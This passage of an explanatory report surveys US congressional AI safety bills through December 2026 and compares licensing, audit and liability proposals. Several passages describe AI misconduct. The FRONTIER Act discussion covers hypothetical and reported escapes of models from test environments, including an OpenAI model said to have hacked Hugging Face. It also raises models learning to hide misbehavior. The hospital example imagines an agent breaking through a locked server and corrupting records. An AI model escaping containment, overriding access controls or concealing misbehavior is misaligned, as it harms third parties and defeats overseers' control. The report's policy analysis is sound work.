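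Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to order a halt would begin almost immediately. If the bill became law after July 20, 2027, most of its measures would start under the president who takes office on January 20, 2029. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but until then the government would have to rely on the emergency power alone, and the officials using it would have no standards for judging a model.

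Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still asking experts for comments and were working "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction". Maloy, the draft's one Republican supporter, praised its clear rules and the room it leaves for Utah and other states to set their own. In the same release from her office, Jacobs emphasized the penalties and the power to stop dangerous models more.

### The MONITOR Act

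On December 3, one day after the SAFE text appeared, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced a package of AI safety legislation. In a release carried by Targeted News Service, he described the MONITOR Act as "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced AI development. The act would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Blumenthal and Hawley outlined this kind of law in 2023 but never wrote the bill.

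Under Schiff's proposal, independent verification organizations, rather than the government, would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. Schiff had been considering this kind of approach since at least September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and wanted a law requiring them.

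The MONITOR Act has no Republican sponsor, even though, according to Hashim and colleagues, it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach to approving models. In September, Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". Trump posted that month that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

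The argument in late 2026 is more about the rules for stopping a model than about whether Washington can stop one. An informal system can move quickly, but the next administration can drop it, and a company treated unfairly has no clear standard to cite in court. A statute would bind officials as well as companies, which may be part of why the White House has not asked for one.

### The proposals compared

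The table summarizes the five main proposals. A dash means that the source reports no rule on that point. The source is Roll Call for the Lieu–Moran bill and Hashim and colleagues for the MONITOR Act.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who tests | Who can block | Internal use | Takes effect | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (September 2023) | Sophisticated general-purpose models, or high-risk uses | Developers, with audits by the licensing body | New independent body | Not treated separately | No date set | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican |
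| Romney group's framework and bill (April and December 2024) | Over 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or for a dangerous field | New oversight body; in the bill, a Commerce Department office | The same body | Framework: notice before training, license only for release | Never; the bill died with the Congress | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats, 1 independent |
| Lieu–Moran bill (July 2026) | Left to CISA | — | Homeland Security, by emergency shutdown order | Left to CISA | — | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican |
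| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Testing before internal deployment | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Advanced models | Independent verification organizations | Commerce Department regulator, by withholding approval | — | — | 1 Democrat |

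The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on transparency and audits that Lori Trahan has revised, would also let the government block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards.

Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is stricter than anything in the table. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in September in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A looser draft that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would make blocking a model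 legally harder than it is today, and the company promised a revision.

### The case against licensing

Opponents of licensing make four main arguments, and they do not apply equally to every proposal.

Republican leaders talk most about China. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that AI companies can regulate themselves and that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported. In the post that Solender quoted, Trump wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way. Johnson was arguing against a halt to development, which a license would not impose. A three-week review would barely affect the race, and a company could keep training its next model while it waited. The argument is much stronger against the SAFE draft's limits on growth, which would slow the research itself and which no Chinese company would have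 to obey.

The sponsors mostly reply that the two aims are compatible. Romney's group put American dominance in the title of its bill and limited the license to the few risks that would matter to any government. Beyer said that safety legislation would "usher in an age of responsible AI innovation". Neither reply addresses a case in which a safety rule causes a delay that a rival exploits. A supporter of growth bounds would have to argue that keeping control of the technology is worth losing some of the lead, or that the United States could get China to accept similar limits. The SAFE sponsors made neither argument when they released their outline.

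Delay is a more practical worry, and the evidence on it favors the critics. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan for mandatory pre-release assessments, points out that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The office would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. On CAISI's present budget, an office applying the MONITOR Act's approval rule would leave finished models waiting, while an office that instead had a power to block releases would be more likely to miss a dangerous model.

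The sponsors have different ways around this. Evaluators who already work inside a company, as in the SAFE draft, could study a model while the company was building it, leaving less to do at the end. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. That counts against the MONITOR Act, which relies on such an industry. Schiff's bill may still get some help from the White House, whose SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. The first auditors could therefore be at work before Congress votes.

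The complaint that licensing favors incumbents goes back to Altman's testimony. When he asked Congress for a licensing agency, many people suspected that he, as head of the best-known AI company, wanted to keep competitors out. A license costs about as much for a small company as for a large one, but the large company already has lawyers and safety staff. The large company can also shape the standards that later applicants must meet.

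A narrow trigger answers much of the concern about small firms. A training run above 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so the Romney bill would not have covered a start-up that adapted someone else's model for hospitals. Trahan has made the same argument for the FRONTIER Act, whose duties depend on a developer's size. She said in a release on Capitol Releases that its audits are for "the largest AI developers". The 2023 framework was much more open to the objection, because its high-risk uses would have covered small firms. Trump has made the opposite complaint, writing in his September post that AI's leaders were asking for rules that could drive their own companies into bankruptcy. The two complaints can't both be right about the same bill, but either could be right about some bill, depending on its threshold and how much it required.

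Open models are the hardest case because nobody can recall published weights. The shutdown order in the Lieu–Moran bill would therefore reach only a company's own servers. A licensing office could never undo a decision to allow open release, so it would have good reason to refuse. Over time, refusals would push development toward companies that keep their weights private, as the incumbents do, but anyone could still download an open model from abroad.

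Romney's group had the best proposal for open models, a separate tier for low-risk models that could be released openly. It would allow most open models and block the few whose misuse could kill many people. But it depends on reviewers identifying those few before release. They would have to judge each model as it would be without its safeguards, because outsiders can often remove those from an open model with a little further training. The 2026 sponsors have said much less about open models. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer did not mention them when they announced their outline, and neither did Lieu or Moran in the statements that Roll Call quoted.

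## What would the transparency and audit bills have required of developers?

The transparency and audit bills would require developers to write down how they decide whether to release a model, publish much of their reasoning and let outsiders check it. The developer would still make the final decision, whereas under a licensing law an official would. The two main transparency and audit bills each had equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors.

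### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), S. 3312, sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It placed most of its duties on the "deployer", the business that uses or operates a system, and fewer on the company that built it. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the bill on November 15, 2023, with Klobuchar as the lead Democrat and three more senators from each party.

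A business would have had to report to the Commerce Secretary on any "high-impact" system, meaning one built specifically to make decisions about people's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance. The first report would have been due before the business put the system to use, and another would have been due every year after that. Each report would have covered the system's purpose, the data it processes, the tests run beforehand and how the business would monitor it afterward. A business that missed a report would have had 15 days to file it before the Secretary could take enforcement action.

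The bill set heavier duties for "critical-impact" systems, which collect biometric data without consent, run critical infrastructure or help make criminal justice decisions. Their operators would have had to assess the risks at least 30 days before making a system public and update the assessment every two years. The Secretary could have asked for more information but could not have blocked a release based on the assessment. Large websites would also have had to tell visitors when AI generated the content they saw.

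None of these requirements depended on computing power. A small program that screened job applicants would have counted as high-impact, but the most capable general-purpose chatbot would not have, because it was not built specifically to make such decisions. The main duties would have applied to frontier developers mostly as suppliers. A developer that sold technology for a critical-impact system would have had to give the customer an overview of the training data, the model's size and architecture, and its known limitations and risks.

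The bill's definition of risk also fit frontier models badly. A "significant risk" had to be severe, intense, highly probable and long-lasting all at once. That definition suits a biased lending program but excludes an unlikely, enormous disaster, which is the main worry about frontier models. The provision closest to that worry directed NIST to develop ways to detect and understand anomalous behavior in AI systems, and it placed no duty on developers.

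The Commerce Committee approved Thune's bill, S. 3312, on July 31, 2024, the same day as the Cantwell–Young testing bill. Cantwell formally reported S. 3312 on December 18 with a complete replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). It became number 723 on the Senate calendar, two places ahead of the testing bill, and both bills expired when the Congress ended 16 days later.

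Thune, the sponsor of a stalled AI bill, gained control of the Senate's schedule when he became majority leader in January 2025. In September 2026 he was still working on a successor, the duty-of-care bill for the most advanced models. He and Klobuchar had by then shifted their focus from the uses of AI to the models themselves.

In December 2023, Representatives Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Don Beyer introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on what developers must disclose about the data and training behind large models. The bill did not require outside audits, and it never left committee.

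### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Besides frontier models, it covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Two more members from each party supported it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The draft would have overridden many state laws. Roll Call reported that one safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

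The draft's frontier provisions would have required safety frameworks and reports on new models and accidents. The largest developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), would also have needed an outside audit every six months. Licensed private firms called independent verification organizations would have done the audits, and the draft would have shielded these firms from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

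Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with the same four supporters as cosponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, in part, to the Science Committee.

The sponsors had tightened several duties in between. The deadline for reporting a serious incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours (Parshall, 2026, *Congress moves at tech pace*). Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, had objected that the June draft measured companies only by revenue, so a laboratory with billions from investors but no products to sell could train frontier models without any duties to the government.

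The July bill starts from computation instead. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it begins training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Two higher tiers depend on the company's size over the previous 36 months, including its affiliates. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out:

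| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size over 36 months | No minimum | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Publishes | A report on each new or substantially changed model | Also a safety framework and a redacted annual audit | Also redacted reports by an independent verifier |
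| Outside check | None | Annual audit of whether it follows its own framework | Also continuing assessment of whether the framework is good enough |
| Reports to Commerce | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Also a summary every three months of risks from internal use, and a yearly registration | Also its response to each of the verifier's reports |

The fine for breaking most of these rules would be up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal attorney general could sue to collect it, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports.

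A company has to pass both size tests to move up a tier, so the new thresholds close only part of the gap that Parshall found. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. If it never released a model, it would have to report incidents but would not have to publish anything.

Companies in the lowest tier could also publish reports with little content. The report on a new model, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* calls a model card, must include the results of risk assessments done under the company's safety framework. But only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller one could truthfully list no assessments.

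### One company under the FRONTIER Act

A company that took in $9 billion over the past three years and spent $14 billion on AI might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, then use another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26, so the model would be covered, and the company's size would put it in the top tier.

The company would first have to write a safety framework, due one year after enactment. The framework would set the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk and explain how the company tests for them. It would also describe how the results affect decisions to release a model or use it internally, how the company protects the weights and how it responds to incidents. For example, a company might commit to giving nobody access to a model that can substantially help a novice make a nerve agent until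 outside chemists have failed to get that help past the safeguards. Commerce would set minimum requirements for the framework by regulation, but the company would choose the levels. If the company later changed the framework significantly, it would have 30 days to publish its reasons.

The company could publish the model card on the day of release, so outsiders would have no chance to object beforehand. The card would list the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, every catastrophic risk assessment and its results, and the extent to which the company used outside testers. The company could redact trade secrets or details of its safeguards, but it would have to publicly explain each redaction and give the Commerce Department the full version. Lying in the card would be a violation, but a reasonable mistake made in good faith would not.

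Once a year, an auditor with no financial stake in the company would have compared what it did with what it promised. For example, if staff had been using the model for two weeks before the outside chemists finished their work, the auditor would have recorded the deviation and the company's explanation. The company would then have had 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A company with a weak framework would have passed the audit by following that framework.

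The independent verifier is supposed to cover that gap. At least every six months, it reports to Commerce and the company at the same time on whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill's test is whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If the verifier expects $50 billion in benefits and a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 10, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten today, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the same model. The test also lets profits for a company and its customers offset a danger to everyone else.

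Suppose engineers find that an unreleased model got out of its test environment and copied files from someone else's server. The bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so the company would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of the discovery. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would also have to tell the police within 24 hours. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but Parshall reads it as covering any escape from a testing environment and asked the sponsors to say so in the text.

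The bill requires the incident report to Commerce to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves any further contents to later regulations. If the verifier decided that its last favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that, and 21 days later Commerce would have the company's plan and the verifier's opinion of it.

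A verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and defying either could cost $10 million a day. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

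If the company reported the escape ten days late, it could owe up to $10 million, about 0.3 percent of its average annual revenue. Incident reports would be confidential, and Commerce would publish only anonymized totals once a year, starting by January 2028. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, cited the escape of an AI system that week as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a statement on Capitol Releases. Under her bill, officials would have learned of the escape quickly, but the public would have learned of it only if the company or its victim disclosed it.

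### The safety groups' objections

Safety groups liked the July bill much more than the June draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* collected their reactions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but he wanted some flaws fixed and thought it would be hard to pass. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, wanted parts of the audit rules clarified and state laws kept in force until the federal replacements were ready. Because a sponsor's office chooses which reactions to print, these reservations are more informative than the praise.

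The most detailed criticism concerned enforcement. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive reports but, as Parshall noted, could not subpoena documents or investigate. Parshall compared this with aviation, where one office collects confidential reports and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Only verifiers would have to report an emergency to the Secretary, and by Parshall's count only about five companies would need a verifier.

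The sponsors had also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection and did not explain why in their summary. An employee could still report an incident confidentially, but the bill would not stop the company from firing that person. This is a serious gap in a system that depends on companies reporting themselves, and a short amendment could restore the earlier language.

Another critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, pointed out that the July text mentions the new Under Secretary mainly in a definition. The text does not establish an office, grant authority to hire staff, or authorize an appropriation. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks and verifiers. CAISI already exists and could have started on them sooner.

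The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so it could not adjust as better training methods let smaller runs produce dangerous models. Parshall asked the sponsors to reverse this rule.

After the escape of the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, pushed to add language on containing models and to hold a markup in September, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A containment rule would go beyond disclosure by requiring a company to keep a model confined as well as report its escape. The markup depended on House leaders and committee chairs, whom members of both parties were publicly urging to act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

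Parshall argues, against those who find disclosure insufficient, that it is unusually valuable now because today's models misbehave openly. Developers who train against the misbehavior they detect may produce models that hide it better. If so, a law that starts collecting reports in 2027 would gather more information than one that starts in 2030. This is a good argument for passing a reporting law soon, but not for leaving out subpoenas.

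### Trahan's revisions of November 19

Trahan's next version addressed several of these complaints. On November 19 she released a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would set up an Office of AI Security, which partly addresses the objection that the July bill assigned duties to a new official without an organization to carry them out.

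The revision also provides for assigned evaluators, which have much less reason to please a developer that did not choose them. Under the July text, a very large developer would hire its own verifier. Commerce would check the verifier's independence before licensing it, but a verifier that wanted to keep a client would still have a reason to go easy on it. The July bill would also shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits. An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules would be immune even then. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license.

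Corrective orders are probably the most important addition. In the July version, a verifier could recommend changes, and the company had 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. The bill required Commerce to write rules on when corrective action was mandatory, but did not itself order companies to fix anything. Short of an imminent catastrophe, the government's main way to put pressure on a company was publicity. A corrective order would let the government act on a weak safeguard before an emergency.

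Developers would also have to report near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not. The aviation system that Parshall admires gets such reports partly by promising that pilots who file promptly will almost always escape discipline. AI companies would have similar reasons not to report, so the rule's value depends on whether prompt reporting protects them from penalties.

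These gains had a political drawback because Obernolte, the lead sponsor of H.R. 9925, had not formally signed on to the revised version. The July text is still officially the bill that he and Trahan put before the House committees, so Trahan's changes would have to be made through an amendment or a new bill. The July bill's even split of three Republicans and three Democrats was one of its main strengths, and Obernolte was its most important Republican.

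### The case that the rules are too heavy

Industry objected to the audits even in the milder June draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted one complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and the data developers would have to share.

The sponsors reply that few companies would be affected. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, stressed that the bill targets only a handful, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reported. Cost is a weak objection for those companies. A company in the top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so even $30 million a year for auditors would be less than 1 percent of its AI spending. Companies just inside the middle tier spend about a tenth as much and would notice the cost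 more.

The critics have a stronger case about duplication. In an ordinary year, a very large developer would file four summaries of internal risks, renew its registration, review its framework, undergo the annual audit and respond to at least two verifier reports. Each verifier report would require a written plan, an opinion on that plan and a further filing to Commerce. The company would also have to pass on the verifier's view of whether it had followed its own framework, which the annual auditor would also assess. Congress could drop the annual audit for the top tier and lose very little.

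The July bill would do much to protect trade secrets. Companies could make auditors work on their premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Material that verifiers' clients give to Commerce would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. But redaction would limit what the public learns, and a company could use it to hide embarrassing information as well as trade secrets. Officials could challenge an overbroad redaction in a verifier's report, and Commerce would have 30 days to review it.

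The greatest legal risk is a First Amendment challenge. Technology trade groups such as NetChoice have used free-speech arguments to block state internet laws, and Parshall expects the same argument against any rule that makes a company publish its views on risk. The July bill has no clause making its override of state rules depend on the federal duties that replace them. If a court struck down the disclosure duties, the override could survive, and companies might face neither set of rules.

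## What happened to the bills on legal liability for harm from AI?

Congress has not changed who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Senators have written bills that would make it easier to sue AI developers, and one that would make it harder, but none has had a recorded vote. One bill came up on the Senate floor in December 2023, but a single senator blocked it.

Legal liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm without requiring an official to inspect their models. A developer that faces a 1 in 100 chance of causing $500 million in damage, and knows it would have to pay, has reason to spend up to $5 million on preventing it. This incentive is weaker when victims can't prove what caused the harm. It is also weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary harm, because a company can't lose more than it owns, however large the damage.

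Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. A safe harbor protects a company from lawsuits if it meets conditions such as publishing information about its product. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's plan for federal rules, argued that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, would create consequences for developers that fail in their other duties. It also noted that OpenAI had proposed this only as a principle, without a workable standard.

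### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Section 230 of the Communications Act protects online services from legal responsibility for what other people post on them. If a user libels someone on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. The rule is hard to apply to generative AI because a chatbot writes its own answers, but does so in response to users' requests. A court could treat an answer as the company's own words or as partly the user's.

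Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 1993 on June 14, 2023, to settle whether Section 230 immunity covers generative AI, according to the copy of the bill on AGORA (2023), an archive of AI laws and policies. As Tech Policy Press explains in its bill tracker, the bill would have removed that immunity when the conduct behind a claim involved using or providing generative AI. It would not have created a new right to sue, so a victim would still have had to prove a claim under existing law.

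The bill's official title refers to waiving immunity, which implies that AI companies have it. *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, instead describes the bill as clarifying that the immunity does not apply. Companies would prefer the first reading because it would let them argue that they keep the immunity until Congress removes it.

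On December 13, 2023, during debate on the annual defense bill, Hawley asked for unanimous consent to take S. 1993 from the Commerce Committee and pass it. Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, objected, which ended the attempt (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2023).

Cruz gave two kinds of reasons. The first was procedural. The committee had held no hearing or markup on the bill. He contrasted this with a 2017 bill that narrowed Section 230 for websites profiting from sex trafficking. That bill went through long committee debate, gained 70 Senate cosponsors and passed with only two votes against it.

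Cruz also objected to the bill itself. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad but feared that repealing large parts of it would increase censorship. He wanted companies to lose protection only when they stifled speech. He also said that investors had put $38 billion into American AI startups that year, more than 14 times the investment in Chinese ones, and he did not want to endanger that lead by letting trial lawyers "sue the living daylights out of every technology company".

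Hawley replied that his bill contained no new regulation and would put AI companies on the same footing as any other business. He said he remembered Cruz suggesting at a hearing that Congress simply let people sue technology companies. Cruz said he was still open to that, in a "focused, targeted way".

The procedural complaint was fair, because a hearing might have narrowed the bill's wording, which could have applied to a social network that merely used AI to summarize a user's post. The argument about investment is weaker. Hawley said that every company witness he asked at that year's Judiciary Committee hearings had denied that Section 230 covered their AI. If they were right, investors already faced the risk of lawsuits, and the bill would have changed little for them.

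Outside critics also attacked the bill's breadth. Two days before the request, R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, joined a coalition letter warning Senate leaders that the bill threatened free expression, content moderation and innovation. R Street's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to invent a harmful lie about a celebrity. S. 1993 would have let the celebrity sue the company, even though the user asked for the lie. But the celebrity would still have had to win in court, and a company whose model normally refuses such requests would have had a good defense.

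If nobody had objected, the Senate would have passed the bill that afternoon and sent it to the House. No other bill on frontier AI had come that close to passing on the floor. The only similar attempts came in September 2026, when Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills in the same way. Tech Policy Press records that the Senate "rejected" Hawley's request, but the Senate never voted on it. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the bill's referral to committee in June 2023 as its last action, so the attempt does not appear in its official history. The bill died when the 118th Congress ended.

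### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley's next liability bill, the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), would create a legal claim, whereas S. 1993 would only have removed a defense. He and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025, the same day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products. A developer would owe damages if it failed to take reasonable care in designing a system, gave inadequate warnings or instructions, or broke an express promise about what the system would do. It would also be strictly liable for a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold, even if it had "exercised all possible care". Victims would not need to have bought anything from the developer, and harm would include financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish as well as injury.

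Several of the bill's rules address the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a model. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not avoid liability by showing that nobody had planned them. A court could infer a defect from the incident itself if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident. A system that broke an applicable safety law would count as defective for the risks that law addressed, while obeying the law would help the developer's case but not decide it. If Congress ever passed binding safety standards for frontier models, the bill would let victims use violations of them in court.

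The bill would also give developers some protection. A person who blamed a system's design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill states this requirement for negligence claims but not for strict liability claims, so courts would have to decide whether a victim could avoid it by suing under strict liability. Proving an alternative could require expensive experts, and few outsiders could show how a developer should have trained a model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers.

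A business that used the system (a "deployer" in the bill) would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to release the deployer from the case, as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States who could receive lawsuits. Neither developers nor deployers could use their terms of service to make users give up their rights.

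The bill would let the federal attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals sue within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. That list omits companies, although the bill defines a claimant to include them and its stated purposes mention harm to businesses. This looks like a drafting error that a committee could easily correct in markup. The bill would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, and states could keep stronger protections.

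The bill has no compute threshold and covers nearly any software that uses algorithms to make predictions or recommendations, so a route planner would fall under the same rules as a frontier model. This breadth makes some sense, since product liability law already applies to products as different as toasters and cars, but it gives many more companies a reason to oppose the bill.

*New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, raises a different concern, about fairness and due process. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier, so a company could face strict liability for a system it had sold before the rule existed. The sponsors probably wanted to help families who had already lost children, since the bill's findings mention teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them.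 Congress could meet most of the objection by applying strict liability only to systems sold after enactment.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes supporters including the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center. Both have a professional interest in more lawsuits, and Cruz's 2023 complaint about trial lawyers could easily be directed at them.

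The bill has since gained cosponsors but has not advanced. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King joined on March 18, 2026, and Marsha Blackburn joined a day later, according to PolicyRisk, which lists no roll-call votes. BillTrack50 lists five sponsors in all and gives the last action as the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

### The RISE Act

By contrast, the RISE Act (S. 2081), sponsored by Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, would make certain AI developers immune from civil liability if they met its safe harbor requirements, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). In return, developers would have to disclose information about their models. The bill is aimed at AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients.

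The argument for this trade is that a trained professional can check an AI tool's work, but only with honest information about its limits. For example, a doctor who knows that a system often misreads one kind of scan can recheck those scans. But disclosure doesn't make a model safer, and a developer that had disclosed a serious flaw would have less reason to spend money fixing it, because someone else would pay for the next accident. The trade also makes much less sense for an AI agent that takes hundreds of actions unsupervised, since the professional would see an error only after the damage was done.

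Lummis introduced the bill on June 12, 2025. Steptoe still listed it as merely introduced in January 2026.

### Liability in the SAFE AI Act draft

By early October 2026, a House Democrat had proposed another draft to help people harmed by AI sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The SAFE AI Act draft, which Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published on December 2, 2026, includes liability rules along with safety standards and a power to block releases. The liability rules cover unintended actions that models take against third parties, meaning people or organizations outside the arrangement between the developer and its customer.

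That narrower target addresses a gap in the law. The law already deals with a person who deliberately uses a model to attack someone, but it is much less clear who should pay when a model attacks someone on its own and every human involved followed ordinary practice.

The AI LEAD Act would only partly fill this gap, because its test for a defective product applies to the system as it was when sold or distributed. For example, after OpenAI's model escaped from internal testing and hacked Hugging Face, the company could have argued under that test that it had sold nothing defective. A rule based on what a model does to outsiders would avoid this problem. Nobody has formally introduced the SAFE draft, so no committee has it yet.

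### One damaged hospital network

In an invented case, a hospital hires an accounting firm to check its bills, and an accountant gives the job to an AI agent bought from a developer. The agent encounters a locked server, gets around the lock without anyone telling it to, and corrupts the hospital's records. Rebuilding them costs $4 million, and the hospital loses another $2 million from canceled operations.

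Today, the hospital would rely mainly on state law and its contract with the accountants. It could recover from the firm by showing that the accountant had given the agent too much access or failed to supervise it, though the contract might cap the amount. It could also sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product for strict liability, and many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could keep the hospital from recovering the $2 million. If the hospital could not prove that anyone had been careless, it or its insurer would probably pay the whole $6 million. S. 1993 would not have helped, because Section 230 concerns content that other people provide, and the harm came from a break-in.

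The AI LEAD Act would shift most of the loss to the developer. If the hospital showed that the agent was defective and unreasonably dangerous in ordinary use, the developer would owe the full $6 million even if it had been careful, and the court would release the accounting firm. If the firm had disabled the agent's permission checks against the developer's intentions, the firm would pay as though it were the developer. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the firm could still owe the full amount. But the hospital would first have to persuade a judge that a company may sue, because the bill doesn't list companies among those who can bring a case.

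Under the RISE Act, a developer that qualified for the safe harbor would pay nothing. The hospital could still sue the accountants, who would remain responsible for their own work. If the accountants had supervised the agent as well as anyone could expect, the hospital would bear the $6 million loss, even if the developer had been negligent.

The hospital's best evidence against the developer might come from an employee who had warned managers that the agent tended to break through access controls. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in the Senate and Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House on May 15, 2025, but Steptoe found no further action on it by January 2026. The whistleblower section that Obernolte and Trahan dropped from their June 2026 draft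 would have protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to DLA Piper.

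## Who kept these bills from a vote, and why?

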